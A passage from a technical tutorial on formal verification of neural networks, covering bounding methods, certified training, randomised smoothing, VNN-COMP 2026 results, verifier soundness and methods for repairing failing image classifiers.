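The inputs cancel, which proves the property and gives the exact maximum. Any line αz with α between 0 and 1 stays on or below ReLU(z), so it gives a lower limit. Choosing α = 1 for the first term and 0 for the second gives y ≥ a − b, which can be as low as −1. Using the same α for both gives y ≥ 0, which is exact. The leading verifier, α,β-CROWN, searches for the slopes α that give the tightest limits.

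A zonotope is another way to keep the connection between values. *Differential Zonotopes for Verifying Global Robustness of DNNs* (2026) defines it as a centre plus a set of directions, each multiplied by its own number between −1 and 1. If a is 0.5 + 0.5e₁ and b is 0.5 + 0.5e₂, where e₁ and e₂ are two of these numbers, then a − b is 0.5e₁ − 0.5e₂, and b − a is its negative.

Branch-and-bound splits the problem into cases. If a is at least b, the second term is zero and y = a − b, which is at most 1. If a is less than b, the first term is zero and y = b − a, which is also at most 1.

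For that network, splitting adds nothing to the linear bounds. It does if we change the second term:

y = ReLU(a − b) + ReLU(a + b − 1)

The true maximum is still 1, but the linear bounds add up to a + 0.5, which can reach 1.5. To prove that y never exceeds 1.2, the verifier first splits on the sign of a − b. If a is less than b, the bound falls to (a + b)/2, which is at most 1, so this case is proved. If a is at least b, the bound can still reach 1.5, so the verifier splits again on the sign of a + b − 1. The output is then either 2a − 1 or a − b, and neither can exceed 1.

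This proof took three cases. A network with 30 ReLUs of undetermined sign could need 2³⁰ cases, more than a billion, unless good bounds settle most of them early. Verifiers can also split an input's range instead of a ReLU's sign, which works best when the network has few inputs.

### Why the worst case is hard

Verifying ReLU networks is NP-hard, so no algorithm can do it for every network in time that grows polynomially with the network's size unless P equals NP, which most computer scientists doubt. Wurm (2026) shows why in *Security Properties of Neural Networks as Decision Problems* by turning a logical formula, made of clauses with three conditions each, into a ReLU network whose output counts the satisfied clauses. Proving that the output never reaches the total number of clauses proves that no assignment satisfies the whole formula. Verifying the network therefore settles whether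 the formula can be satisfied, which is the NP-complete problem 3-SAT.

For n variables and m clauses, Wurm's network needs only 4n + 2m + 1 nodes besides its inputs. Researchers could once combine compact constructions like this with the Exponential Time Hypothesis, the assumption that 3-SAT takes exponential time, to argue that verification does too in the worst case. In October 2026 OpenAI's AI refuted the hypothesis with a machine-checked proof, as Lance Fortnow (2026) reports in *The Exponential Time Refutation*. Anthropic published its own refutation the same month, in *A 2^o(n) Time Algorithm for 3-SAT* (2026). Lower bounds that rest on the hypothesis are therefore no longer justified. P versus NP remains open, and the NP-hardness of verification never depended on the hypothesis.

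Wurm shows that verifying a claim that also covers faults in the stored weights, such as those caused by radiation, is NP-hard even for networks without ReLUs. These networks are easy to verify when the weights are fixed.

These results concern the hardest cases, and particular networks can be much easier to verify. *The 7th International Verification of Neural Networks Competition (VNN-COMP 2026)* (Ladner, Kaulen and colleagues, 2026) reports on an annual contest between verifiers. Its ACAS Xu benchmark has 186 properties of small networks that advise aircraft on avoiding collisions. The original proof attempts took from seconds to days, and some never finished. In 2026, three verifiers each settled all 186, with a limit of 116 seconds per property.

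### Training networks that are easier to verify

A verifier can fail to prove that a network is robust on an image even when it is, because the bounds the verifier computes become looser from layer to layer. Certified training addresses this by training the network so that these bounds stay tight.

Adversarial training lowers the loss on the most damaging input that an attack finds, which underestimates the true worst case. Interval training lowers an upper limit on the loss over the whole perturbation set, which usually overestimates it. A method called MTL-IBP mixes the two, with a weight w between 0 and 1:

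loss = (1 − w) × loss on the adversarial example + w × interval limit on the loss

Konstantin Kaulen used MTL-IBP to train six image classifiers for VNN-COMP 2026. Kaulen then ran α,β-CROWN on 10,000 test images per network, with a limit of 1,000 seconds per image:

| Dataset and L-infinity bound | Network | Standard accuracy | Certified accuracy | Undecided |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| CIFAR-10, 2/255 | CNN-7 | 83.54% | 66.04% | 6.58% |
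| CIFAR-10, 2/255 | Wide CNN-7 | 85.37% | 60.28% | 14.33% |
| CIFAR-10, 8/255 | CNN-7 | 57.19% | 35.49% | 1.34% |
| CIFAR-10, 8/255 | Wide CNN-7 | 57.74% | 34.60% | 1.32% |
| TinyImageNet, 1/255 | CNN-7 | 41.21% | 27.81% | 2.36% |
| TinyImageNet, 1/255 | Wide CNN-7 | 41.89% | 28.35% | 4.01% |

Undecided images can leave it unclear which of two networks is more robust. At 2/255, the true worst-case accuracy of the ordinary CNN-7 lies between 66.04% and 72.62%, and that of the wide one between 60.28% and 74.61%. These ranges overlap, so the wide network may be the more robust of the two and only harder to verify. Settling the question could take a lot of computing time, since the 2,994 undecided cases in the table have already used the equivalent of almost 35 days.

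Certified training also greatly reduces accuracy on unaltered images. The adversarially trained model at the top of the RobustBench leaderboard correctly classifies 93.68% of unaltered CIFAR-10 images and 73.71% under AutoAttack at 8/255, while CNN-7 correctly classifies only 57.19% of unaltered images. A better attack could lower the 73.71% figure, but if the proofs are right, no attack can reduce CNN-7's accuracy on those test images below 35.49%.

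### Randomised smoothing

For large networks, bounds become slow to calculate and loose. Randomised smoothing avoids these calculations by treating the network as a black box. It builds a new classifier that runs the original network on many copies of an image, each with different random noise added, and returns the most common label.

Suppose the noise is Gaussian, with standard deviation σ for every pixel value, and the network gives the winning label with a probability of at least p, where p is above 0.5. The smoothed classifier then returns the same label for every image within this straight-line (L2) distance:

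R = σ × Φ⁻¹(p)

Φ⁻¹ is the inverse of the standard normal distribution function. The formula works because a small change to the image moves the cloud of noisy copies only slightly. The old and new clouds largely overlap, so a label with a big majority in one must still have a majority in the other.

Suppose σ is 0.25 and the network labels all 3,000 noisy copies of a stop-sign photograph "stop". The sampling calculation used for probabilistic robustness then gives a p of at least 0.999 with 95% confidence. Φ⁻¹(0.999) is 3.09, so R is about 0.77. For a colour image of 32 by 32 pixels, this distance covers every image in which no pixel value changes by more than about 3.5 steps, less than half the usual bound of 8.

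At 95% confidence, there is a 5% chance that an unusually favorable sample makes the calculation overestimate p, in which case the guarantee may be false. This doesn't mean that 5% of the images within this distance may fail. If p really is at least 0.999, none of them changes the smoothed classifier's answer. An engineer who certified 1,000 photographs at this confidence level should allow for up to about 50 such overestimates on average. Higher confidence and more samples reduce the risk but never remove it. A deterministic proof has no sampling risk, although it can still be wrong if the verifier has a bug.

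The guarantee also applies only to the smoothed classifier, not to the original network. To classify each new image, the smoothed classifier has to run the network on many noisy copies of it. At 1,000 copies per frame, video at 30 frames a second would require 30,000 runs every second.

Another approach limits how fast a network's scores can change as its input changes. If the gap between the two highest scores can shrink by at most K, called a Lipschitz constant, for each unit of distance from the original input, a gap of m guarantees that the answer stays the same up to a distance of m/K. This guarantee is deterministic. LipNeXt, which *Should We Pay This Much for Robustness?* (2026) cites, extends the approach to models with a billion weights.

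### The 2026 verification competition

VNN-COMP 2026 compared 13 verifiers on hardware of equal cost. Its main track had 24 benchmarks with 3,373 instances, each consisting of a network, a property and a time limit. Verifiers earned 10 points for a correct proof or counterexample, lost 150 for an incorrect result, and received none for an undecided instance. The organisers scaled the points so that the best verifier on each benchmark scored 100, then added up each verifier's scores across the benchmarks.

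| Verifier | Score | Instances solved | Proved | Counterexamples | Incorrect results |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| α,β-CROWN | 2,344.0 | 3,164 (94%) | 1,982 | 1,182 | 1 |
| Vibecheck | 2,278.6 | 3,108 (92%) | 1,947 | 1,161 | 0 |
| PyRAT | 1,813.6 | 2,679 (79%) | 1,586 | 1,093 | 0 |
| NeuralSAT | 1,725.5 | 2,637 (78%) | 1,639 | 998 | 94 |
| NNV | 1,149.5 | 1,991 (59%) | 1,028 | 963 | 0 |
| SuperSimple | 665.3 | 1,551 (46%) | 544 | 1,007 | 14 |

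α,β-CROWN also won the previous year, as Kaulen, Ladner and colleagues (2025), in *The 6th International Verification of Neural Networks Competition (VNN-COMP 2025)*, report. The newcomer Vibecheck came within 3% of its score. Doug Wehbe and Stanley Bak made Vibecheck in two months by having an AI coding tool, Claude Code, write it. Bak is also a general chair of the competition, according to the VNN-COMP website.

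The last column includes missing or invalid counterexamples, so it is not a count of false proofs. Of NeuralSAT's 94 incorrect results, 86 came from a single text benchmark and reduced its score there to zero. Without those penalties, it would have scored about 89 on that benchmark and narrowly overtaken PyRAT.

SuperSimple, Kaulen's baseline, combines a PGD attack with linear bounds and doesn't split the problem into cases. It found 85% as many counterexamples as α,β-CROWN but only 27% as many proofs. SuperSimple ran on only 17 benchmarks, while α,β-CROWN ran on 24, so the comparison overstates the benefit of splitting.

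α,β-CROWN solved 94% of the instances but may settle a different share of an engineer's own questions, because its developers proposed or helped to propose seven of the 24 benchmarks, and several benchmarks leave out images that simple methods can already verify. Results also vary widely between networks. On VGGNet-16, an ImageNet classifier with 138 million weights, α,β-CROWN proved all 18 properties, some of which let only a few pixels change. On a set of traffic-sign classifiers whose weights are mostly restricted to +1 and −1, no verifier proved any of the 45 properties, and α,β-CROWN found counterexamples to 36 of them, at bounds from 1 to 15 steps.

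### What the detector proofs cover

The competition's YOLO benchmark uses a much smaller version of the object detector YOLOv2. This network takes images of 52 by 52 pixels and returns 845 boxes, five for each cell of a 13 by 13 grid. The property holds if, for every permitted change to the image, at least one box still gives the object the right label with enough confidence. α,β-CROWN proved the property for 66 of the 72 instances, and no verifier found a counterexample for the other six.

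A proof of this property rules out losing the object altogether, but it leaves out several things that a car needs:

- how well the box fits, since the published description sets no minimum IoU
- invented objects, because the other 844 boxes may report anything
- other objects in the image, each of which needs its own proof
- the later processing that merges overlapping boxes, because the property concerns the network's raw output
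- fog, glare and other changes outside the stated pixel bound

A full-size detector is a different network, so none of these proofs carries over to it.

### What the text proofs cover

The text benchmark, safeNLP, has two small classifiers. One recognises users who are asking whether they are talking to a machine, and the other handles medical queries. Its developers built each property as follows:

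1. Take a sentence from the positive class and generate versions with the same intended meaning, by changing characters, words or the whole sentence.
2. Turn each version into a list of 30 numbers, using a language model called Sentence-BERT.
3. Find the smallest box that contains all these lists, by taking the lowest and highest value of each number.
4. Ask whether the classifier gives the positive label at every point in the box.

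α,β-CROWN and Vibecheck settled all 1,080 instances, with 418 proofs and 662 counterexamples. These classifiers have only about 4,000 weights, and the proofs do not cover Sentence-BERT, which does most of the work of interpreting the sentence. A new paraphrase may fall outside the box, where the proof guarantees nothing. In the other direction, a counterexample may be a point that matches nothing a user could type.

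The box can also contain a sentence with the opposite meaning. If "I do not have chest pain" lies inside the box for "I have chest pain", a successful proof guarantees that both get the same label. The proof would be valid, but the patient without chest pain would get the wrong answer. Someone therefore has to check the meaning of the generated sentences and try negations before relying on the proof.

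### Larger transformers

The competition's vision transformers have two or three layers and at most 76,000 weights. When each pixel value could change by at most 1/255, or one step, α,β-CROWN proved 123 of 200 properties. The networks classify only about 60% of unaltered CIFAR-10 images correctly.

For language models, the largest published proofs from 2026 still cover only parts of a model. In *The Misery of Mechanistic Interpretability*, Ladner and Althoff (2026) worked with five families of models, including GPT-2. For each word, they formed the smallest convex set containing the embeddings of its synonyms, which avoids listing every combination of synonyms. They then proved limits on how far a simpler stand-in network, used to interpret one layer, can differ from the original. The proof covers the interpretation of that layer but does not extend to the model's answers.

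Ladner and Althoff state that verifiers do not yet scale to the full GPT-2 model, so they built the set of possible values separately at each layer. The resulting proofs do not combine into a proof for the whole network. Many such proofs would fail anyway, because replacing one word with a synonym changed GPT-2's predicted next word in 21% of cases. *Certified Mechanistic Interpretability* (2026) also proves limits for GPT-2, whose smallest version has 124 million weights, but only for attention in the first two layers.

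Memory is the first of three obstacles to larger proofs. Vorobyov and Ilyushin (2026) note in *Scaling Neural Network Verification with Tensor Parallelism and Fully Sharded Data Parallelism* that standard programs must fit the network and its bounds on one graphics processor, and they adapt methods for splitting the work across several.

The transformer's attention mechanism is also hard to bound tightly, because it multiplies quantities that all depend on the input. *Vertex-Softmax* (2026) and *Parameterized Abstract Interpretation for Transformer Verification* (Huang, Wei and colleagues, 2026) both present methods for transformers.

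The remaining difficulty is defining the inputs. With a vocabulary of 32,000 words and word parts, there are about 10⁹⁰ possible texts made of 20 of these. *From Transformers to Weighted Automata* (2026) argues that a verifier that can only run the model would have to try every text in the worst case, so the set needs a structure that a program can analyze. The paper also objects to Lipschitz limits for language models because they measure distances between embeddings instead of changes to the text, become too pessimistic over many layers, and prevent the sharp shifts of attention that some tasks need.

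*Evaluating and Improving the Robustness of Large Language Models* (2026) also says that formal verification has so far been limited to small networks, but predicts that proofs of individual properties will become feasible for models with billions of weights. Smoothing is easier to extend to large models because it does not need bounds for each layer. *CertMoE* (2026) applies it to mixture-of-experts language models, which use only some of their parts to process each word. An engineer would still need to check which changes to the text the guarantee covers.

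### When the verifier is wrong

A counterexample is easy to check by running the network on it, but a false proof can go unnoticed. VNN-COMP penalises a false proof only if the right answer is known or another verifier finds a valid counterexample.

On the vision-transformer benchmark, a verifier called ACT reported all 200 properties as proved, compared with 123 for α,β-CROWN. These proofs may be correct, but the competition does not establish that they are. ACT received full marks because nobody produced a counterexample, but the benchmark's developers had already removed most images on which a strong PGD attack succeeded. They warn that the benchmark may not reveal unsound verifiers. ACT also gave ten incorrect results on other benchmarks.

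In 2023, the verifier Marabou reported that it had proved 100% of the same benchmark, but these results later turned out to be unsound, according to *SoundnessBench* (Zhou, Shen and colleagues, 2024). *SoundnessBench* tests verifiers on properties known to be false. Zhou, Shen and colleagues trained 26 small networks to make an error at a chosen point while staying correct nearby. They kept only the errors that neither AutoAttack nor PGD with 1,000 restarts of 5,000 steps had found, which left 206 hidden counterexamples.

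α,β-CROWN, NeuralSAT and the 2023 version of Marabou all "proved" some of these false properties. In one network with nine hidden counterexamples, α,β-CROWN and NeuralSAT each reported all nine properties as proved when they split on the signs of activations. Both relied on the same library, auto_LiRPA, which wrongly assumed that a layer that averages blocks of pixels always moves by exactly one block at a time. The library's developers have since fixed the bug. Two verifiers that agree are therefore weak evidence if they share the code that calculates the bounds.

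Finding no bugs in a verifier does not prove that it is sound. PyRAT passed every test it supported, but the test networks had at most 75 inputs and a limited range of layer types.

### Rounding errors

A proof that assumes exact arithmetic can also be wrong for the computer that runs the network, because the computer rounds numbers. In 32-bit floating-point arithmetic, for example, adding 1 to 16,777,216 gives 16,777,216, because the format cannot store the next whole number. Networks rarely involve such large numbers, but small rounding errors can still change the label when two scores are almost equal.

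Earlier editions of VNN-COMP accepted counterexamples that broke the stated limits by a small tolerance, so one verifier could prove a property and another could "disprove" it without either being wrong. VNN-COMP 2026 requires a counterexample's input to satisfy the limits exactly. If its output misses the failure condition by no more than 0.0001, the counterexample still earns full points, but the organisers do not use it to penalise a verifier that reported a proof.

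One way to account for rounding error is to round every lower limit down and every upper limit up during the proof. PyRAT's developers describe its calculations as sound for floating-point arithmetic on an ordinary processor, but not on a graphics processor. Another way is to verify the code that will run. *Floating-Point Neural Network Verification at the Software Level* (2025) provides 912 pieces of neural-network code for testing this approach, each with a known correct answer.

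### Proofs that another program can check

A verifier can also output a proof for a separate program to check. For the first small network, the proof would contain the two upper lines, and the checker would confirm that each is valid and that they add up to 1. For the second, the proof would list the three cases with a bound for each, and the checker would also confirm that the cases cover every input. The checker can be far simpler than the verifier, so people can inspect it more thoroughly.

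Zhou and colleagues point out that existing systems of this kind work only with particular verifiers. The organisers of VNN-COMP hope to eventually require a checkable record for every proof. Some records may be very long because a proof by branch-and-bound can involve millions of cases.

An engineer can train a small network with the same types of layer as the real one, plant a hidden counterexample in it, and check whether the verifier wrongly reports a proof. A second verifier with its own code for calculating bounds gives a further check. The engineer should also run any counterexample on the car's hardware, since an error there matters even if it would not occur in exact arithmetic.

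## Repairing a model that fails

Tests and verifiers can show an engineer where a model fails, but correcting those failures without causing new ones is a separate problem. The engineer starts with a trained model, a repair set of inputs that it gets wrong, and the correct outputs for them. Sotoudeh and Thakur (2021), in *Provable Repair of Deep Neural Networks*, set four requirements for the repaired model and the method that produces it:

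- **Efficacy.** The model is right on every input in the repair set.
- **Generalisation.** It is also right on similar inputs.
- **Locality.** It behaves as before on dissimilar inputs.
- **Efficiency.** The repair does not take too much computation.

The requirements conflict because the model uses the same weights for every input, so changing a weight to correct its output for a foggy stop sign can change its scores for every other photograph.

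Many methods therefore allow some loss of accuracy. In *Shapley-Guided Neural Repair Approach via Derivative-Free Optimization*, Sun, Chen and colleagues (2026) count a repair as successful if a measure of the failure drops below a threshold and accuracy falls by no more than a set tolerance. With a tolerance of one percentage point and 10,000 test images, a repair can count as successful even if the model misclassifies 100 more images than before, and all 100 could be images of stop signs.

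### Finding the cause

Changing the weights is sometimes the wrong response. Suppose a classifier labels some stop signs "speed limit 80". The engineer can check for several causes:

| Possible cause | Check | Action |
|---|---|---|
| Wrong label in the test data | Have people label the failing images without seeing the existing labels | Correct the label and leave the model alone |
| Preprocessing error, such as swapped red and blue values | Run one photograph through the training software and the car's software, and compare the numbers that reach the model | Correct the software and leave the weights alone |
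| Missing training data | Count the training images that show the condition | Collect or generate more, then retrain |
| Badly learned feature, such as reliance on the background | Change the background and see whether the answer changes | Retrain on images that break the link, or edit the weights |
| Missing information in the image | Ask whether a person can read the sign | Add a sensor or restrict use |

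If the engineer retrained the model to cope with swapped colours, it could start failing as soon as somebody corrected the software.

A set of failures may have several causes. HUDD, a tool that Fahmy, Pastore and colleagues (2020), in *Supporting DNN Safety Analysis and Retraining through Heatmap-based Unsupervised Learning*, developed with a supplier of car sensors, separates them as follows:

1. For each failing image, calculate how much every neuron contributed to the answer. The result for one layer is a heatmap.
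2. Measure the distance between the heatmaps of every pair of images, layer by layer.
3. Start with each image in its own group and repeatedly merge groups, keeping the images within each group as similar as possible.
4. Use the layer that produces the most compact groups.

Engineers then look at a few images from each group. One model classified a driver's gaze into one of eight directions. In some groups, the gaze was close to the boundary between two directions, which more training data can help with. In another, the drivers were looking straight ahead, which the classifier had no label for, so it needed a new one. The simulator had produced unlikely face positions in yet another group, so the simulator needed improving.

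Grouping also makes rare causes easier to notice. The simulator seldom produced images of heads turned as far as possible to one side, so failures on those images barely affected average accuracy.

Each group only suggests a cause. Vares and Johnson (2025), in *Causality-Driven Neural Network Repair*, point out that wrong predictions come from a combination of the network's structure, the input and interactions between neurons. An engineer who suspects fog can add it to images the model classifies correctly and check whether it then misclassifies them.

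### Retraining on selected or generated images

If the cause is missing data, HUDD can also reduce the cost of labelling more. Engineers collect a large set of new, unlabelled images, and HUDD selects those whose heatmaps are closest to the groups of failures. The number it selects for a group is:

test set size × s × (1 − test accuracy) × group's share of the failures

Here s is a fraction that depends on the labelling budget, and Fahmy and colleagues used 0.3. With 10,000 test images, 90% accuracy and a group containing a fifth of the failures, HUDD selects 10,000 × 0.3 × 0.1 × 0.2 = 60 images.

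After people have labelled the selected images, HUDD duplicates some at random until all the groups are the same size, so that rare causes of failure are as well represented as common ones. It then continues training the model from its existing weights, on both the original training images and the new ones. Keeping the original images helps preserve what the model already does correctly.

The formula assumes that the new images cause errors as often as the test images did, and for the same reasons. If engineers collected the new images in a different season, HUDD may select too few of them or miss a new kind of failure. HUDD also uses failures from the test set, so engineers need fresh test images to judge the repaired model.

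DeepRepair is for cases when engineers have only a few failures to work from. Yu, Qi and colleagues (2020) explain in *DeepRepair* that a model trained only on these would overfit, meaning it would learn those particular images and do badly on others. DeepRepair instead uses style transfer to copy the look of the failures onto the original training images. Given a clear photograph of a dog and a failing photograph taken in fog, it produces an image of the dog in fog, which keeps the label of the clear photograph.

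In their experiments, Yu and colleagues used 1,000 failures for each type of corruption. DeepRepair sorts the failures into five groups and mostly copies the style of images near the centre of each group. It can also add ordinary changes, such as a rotation, before blending the result with the original image. For each training image x with label y, it makes two altered versions, x₁ and x₂, and trains the model to reduce:

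loss(x, y) + λ × D(p(x), p(x₁), p(x₂))

The function p gives the model's probabilities for each label, and D measures how much the three sets of probabilities differ. The second term therefore rewards the model for giving the same answer with and without the fog, and λ sets the weight of this term.

Style transfer suits failures caused by changes to the whole image, such as fog, noise or low contrast. It is less suitable for local changes, such as a branch hiding half of a sign. The images it generates need the same audit as other generated tests.

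### Searching for a few weights to change

Retraining is meant to improve overall accuracy, so it may not fix a particular error. Sohn, Kang and Yoo (2019) give the example of mistaking a stop sign for a 60 km/h speed limit, which matters more than a mistake about parking. Their tool, Arachne, changes a small number of weights to correct one kind of error.

Arachne first calculates two values for each weight: how strongly the model's loss responds to a change in the weight, and how much the weight contributes to the output. It calculates both on the failing inputs and on an equal number of inputs that the model gets right, then combines them:

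suspicion = value on failing inputs / (1 + value on correct inputs)

Suppose the loss's sensitivity to one weight is 6 on failing inputs and 2 on correct ones, which gives the weight a suspicion of 2. A second weight, with sensitivities of 5 and 0.25, has a suspicion of 4. The second is the better candidate for repair because changing it should disturb fewer correct answers. Arachne keeps each weight unless another weight has higher suspicion on both measures, which usually leaves fewer than 30.

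It then searches for new values with differential evolution. This method keeps a population of 100 candidate repairs and creates new ones by adding the difference between two candidates to a third. A new candidate replaces an old one if its fitness is at least as high:

fitness = sum of scores on correct inputs + α × sum of scores on failing inputs

An input scores 1 if the candidate classifies it correctly and 1/(loss + 1) if not. The default α of 10 makes the search heavily favour corrections. If a wrong answer has a loss of 1, it scores 0.5, so correcting one failure adds 5 to the fitness and breaking a correct answer subtracts 0.5. The search would therefore accept a candidate that corrects one failure and breaks nine correct answers. For a safety-critical model, the engineer may want a lower α or a strict limit on which answers can change.

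Arachne needs no new training data, but it cannot help if the network's design is unsuitable for the task. In the first version of the paper, Sohn and colleagues present this kind of patch as a temporary measure until engineers can retrain the model properly.

SHARPEN, a 2026 method from Sun and colleagues, instead chooses the weights using Shapley values, which divide a joint result among the parts that produced it. Suppose neuron 1 alone raises the score of a wrong label by 2, neuron 2 alone does not raise it, and the two together raise it by 6. Neuron 1 contributes 2 if added first and 6 if added second, so its Shapley value is the average, 4. Neuron 2 contributes 0 if added first and 4 if added second, so its value is 2. Measuring each neuron alone would have missed neuron 2's contribution.

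Exact Shapley values take too long to calculate for a large network, so SHARPEN approximates them with one backward pass. It finds the layers, and then the neurons, whose contributions differ most between faulty and normal behaviour. A search method called CMA-ES then adjusts those neurons' weights. CMA-ES learns which weights need to change together, which helps when changing one is useful only if another changes too.

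Sun and colleagues tested how much the choice of neurons matters. On one CIFAR-10 classifier, adjusting the neurons that SHARPEN selected cut an attack's success rate by 95%, while adjusting randomly chosen neurons cut it by only 0.5%. The choice clearly matters, but the test is weaker evidence of robustness, because they used a single-step attack and drew the repair and test examples from the same collection of successful attacks. A new attack on the repaired model might find other adversarial examples.

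SHARPEN is also harder to apply to some failures than to others. Its main example is a backdoor, a hidden trigger that an attacker plants through the training data. SHARPEN locates the backdoor by comparing the faulty model with a clean version from before the attack, which an engineer may not have.

### Solving for a weight change

A search can end without finding a repair, leaving the engineer unsure whether one exists. A solver can determine whether a repair exists in the last layer of a network. The earlier layers turn each image into a list of features, and the last layer multiplies these by weights to get a score for each label.

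Suppose there are two features and two classes. Class A has the weights (1, 0) and class B has (0, 1). An image with the features (1, 2) belongs to A, but A scores 1 and B scores 2. The engineer wants the correct class to lead by at least 0.1, and allows changes only to A's weights. Adding 0.55 to A's second weight achieves this:

| Features | Correct class | A's score before | A's score after | B's score | Result |
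|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| (1, 2), to repair | A | 1 | 2.1 | 2 | Corrected |
| (0, 1), protected | B | 0 | 0.55 | 1 | Still right |
| (1, 1.5), unprotected | B | 1 | 1.825 | 1.5 | Now wrong |

This is the smallest total change to the weights that corrects the first image, but it makes the model misclassify the third. Minimising the change to the weights therefore does not necessarily minimise the change in the model's behaviour.

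The engineer can try to protect the third image as well. If d₁ and d₂ are the changes to A's two weights, the requirements are:

- (1, 2) must be A: d₁ + 2d₂ ≥ 1.1
- (0, 1) must be B: d₂ ≤ 0.9
- (1, 1.5) must be B: d₁ + 1.5d₂ ≤ 0.4

Subtracting the last requirement from the first gives 0.5d₂ ≥ 0.7, so d₂ must be at least 1.4. The limit is 0.9, so there is no solution. Changing B's weights too would not help. However, if the engineer may also add a constant to A's score, the weights (−0.2, 1.4) and a constant of −0.5 meet all three requirements. Whether a solution exists therefore depends on which kinds of change the engineer allows.

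Problems of this form are called linear programs, and standard software solves them efficiently. An earlier layer is much harder to repair this way, because changing a weight there can also change which ReLUs are active. The output then follows a different formula, and finding a repair becomes NP-hard.

Sotoudeh and Thakur avoid this with PRDNN, which makes two copies of the network. One copy keeps its original weights and determines which ReLUs are active. The other calculates the output, and PRDNN changes the weights of one layer in that copy only. Since the set of active ReLUs for a given input no longer depends on the changed weights, the output varies linearly with them, and the repair is a linear program again. The solver returns the smallest change to that layer that meets the requirements, or proves that no such change exists. The repaired model is a new kind of network, so the software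 that runs it has to support it.

Later methods build on similar ideas. According to Sun and colleagues, APRNN also uses linear programming, while AutoRIC uses quadratic programming, where the quantity to minimise can include squared terms. They add that methods with guarantees often struggle with large networks and may work only with certain activation functions.

### Guarantees for points and for regions

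PRDNN can give two kinds of guarantee. One is a point guarantee, which covers a finite list of inputs, such as 50 foggy photographs, and works for networks with almost any activation function. The guarantee holds only for those exact pixel values, so it no longer applies to a photograph if even one value changes by a single step.

A region guarantee covers every input in a continuous set. In one of Sotoudeh and Thakur's examples, fog cuts a digit classifier's accuracy from 96.5% to 20%. They take a clear image and a foggy version of it, and require the classifier to label every blend of the two correctly. These blends form a straight line between the images and include infinitely many levels of fog.

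PRDNN can repair a ReLU network for infinitely many inputs by checking only a finite number of them. The network's scores change linearly between a finite number of bends, so if the correct label has the highest score at both ends of a linear piece, it has the highest score everywhere along it. PRDNN keeps the bends in the same place during the repair, so it only has to check the ends of each piece.

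A small network in the paper shows how this works. The requirement is an output between −0.8 and −0.4 for every input from 0.5 to 1.5, and the output bends at 1. The repair changes one weight by 0.2:

| Input | Output before | Output after |
|---|---|---|
| 0.5 | −0.5 | −0.4 |
| 1 | −1 | −0.8 |
| 1.5 | −1 | −0.7 |

All three outputs are now within the limits, so every output between them is too.

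The number of pieces grows quickly with the number of directions in which the input can vary. In practice, Sotoudeh and Thakur's method can handle lines of inputs for large networks and flat, two-dimensional regions of inputs for medium-sized ones. A per-pixel bound on a 32-by-32 colour image defines a region with 3,072 dimensions, far more than the method can handle.

Both kinds of guarantee cover only the points or regions listed in the requirements. The solver can choose a change that alters the answer for any other input, as it did for the image with features (1, 1.5). A guarantee for one digit in fog does not cover another digit in fog, thicker fog on the same digit, or real fog that looks different from the simulated kind. Adding correctly classified images to the requirements protects those images, but each one makes it more likely that no solution exists.

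### Counterexample-guided repair

For larger regions, a method can alternate between finding failures and correcting them. Bauer-Marquart, Boetius and colleagues (2021), in *SpecRepair*, do this as follows:

1. Search the region for inputs that break the requirement, using an optimiser that looks for the worst violation.
2. Retrain the network with a penalty for each counterexample, and double the penalty if the counterexample remains.
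3. Search again, and return to step 2 if there are new counterexamples.
4. When the search finds none, run a verifier. If the verifier finds a counterexample, return to step 2.

The penalty is proportional to the size of the violation. If an output misses its limit by 0.4, it adds 0.4 to the training loss at first, and 0.8 if the violation is the same size after the penalty weight doubles once. The ordinary loss stays in the sum to help preserve accuracy. Because the verifier is slow, it runs only after the search finds no more violations, which usually means running it once.

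A final proof covers the whole region, but the process may never produce one. Correcting one counterexample can create another, and the verifier may fail to decide whether any remain. Bauer-Marquart and colleagues tried 36 repairs of the ACAS Xu collision-avoidance networks. Of these, 28 ended in a proof, two ended undecided, and six reached the three-hour time limit.

Satisfying many requirements at once is also harder. On a digit classifier, SpecRepair succeeded in all 100 attempts to guarantee the right label for every input within an L-infinity distance of 0.03 (about 8 steps) of a single image. When one repair had to cover 25 such images, it succeeded in three of four attempts.

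### What each method needs

The choice of repair method often depends on what data the engineer has. Sotoudeh and Thakur note that the original training data may be private, lost or subject to deletion rules. *DeepPatch* proposes a repair method for when this data is unavailable, and warns that retraining on corrupted images alone may greatly reduce accuracy on clean ones.

| Method | Data | Access to the model | Computing | Guarantee |
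|---|---|---|---|---|
| Retraining (HUDD, DeepRepair) | Failures and the original training data; HUDD also needs new images | Weights and training software; HUDD also needs neuron values | Further training, which can take days for a large model | None |
| Weight search (Arachne, SHARPEN) | Failures and some correctly classified inputs | Weights, gradients or neuron values | Many runs of the model; SHARPEN's backdoor repairs took 80 seconds on average | None |
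| Constraint solving (PRDNN) | Points or regions with their required outputs | Weights and the network's structure | Grows with the size of the layer and the number of requirements | The stated points or regions |
| Counterexample-guided repair (SpecRepair) | A precise requirement, and training data or samples of the original model's answers | Weights, training software and a suitable verifier | Repeated training plus a proof; typically 10 minutes for ACAS Xu and 71 for a small CIFAR-10 network | The stated region, if the proof succeeds |

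A linear program for repairing even one layer can become large. If the last layer has 512 features and ten labels, the solver must choose 5,120 weights. Each image adds nine requirements, one for each wrong label, so 1,000 images add 9,000.

All four approaches need the model's weights. An engineer who uses a model through another company's online service generally has to ask the company for a repair or change the system around the model.

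### Retraining, restricting use or withdrawing the model

Once engineers understand a group of failures, they have to decide how urgent it is. *Supporting Safety Analysis of Image-processing DNNs through Clustering-based Approaches* (2023) recommends judging how likely each failure scenario is, how it affects safety and which countermeasures are possible.

Retraining is usually the best response when the training data lacks examples of a condition and engineers can collect them. Editing the weights makes more sense when one specific error needs a quick correction or the training data is no longer available. In both cases, the old model may have to stay in use for a while, so engineers also have to decide whether that is safe.

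Restricting use can reduce the risk if the system can recognise the conditions under which it fails. A car that misses stop signs in fog could disable self-driving in fog, but only if it detects the fog reliably and early enough to hand over control or stop safely. NHTSA is currently investigating Tesla's driver-assistance system for a possible weakness of this kind. If the camera cannot capture enough information, more training will not solve the problem. The tool paper *HUDD* (2022) suggests adding a camera at a different angle for borderline cases.

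An engineer should withdraw the model from the task if a failure could cause serious harm, the system cannot detect when a failure is likely, and no other safeguard would prevent the harm. For example, a classifier might occasionally classify a clean stop sign in clear daylight as "speed limit 80", with no visible pattern to the errors. Restricting the weather or locations in which the model is used would not reliably avoid these errors. The engineer can go back to an earlier version of the model only if tests show that it does not make the same error.

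## Checking whether a repair generalises

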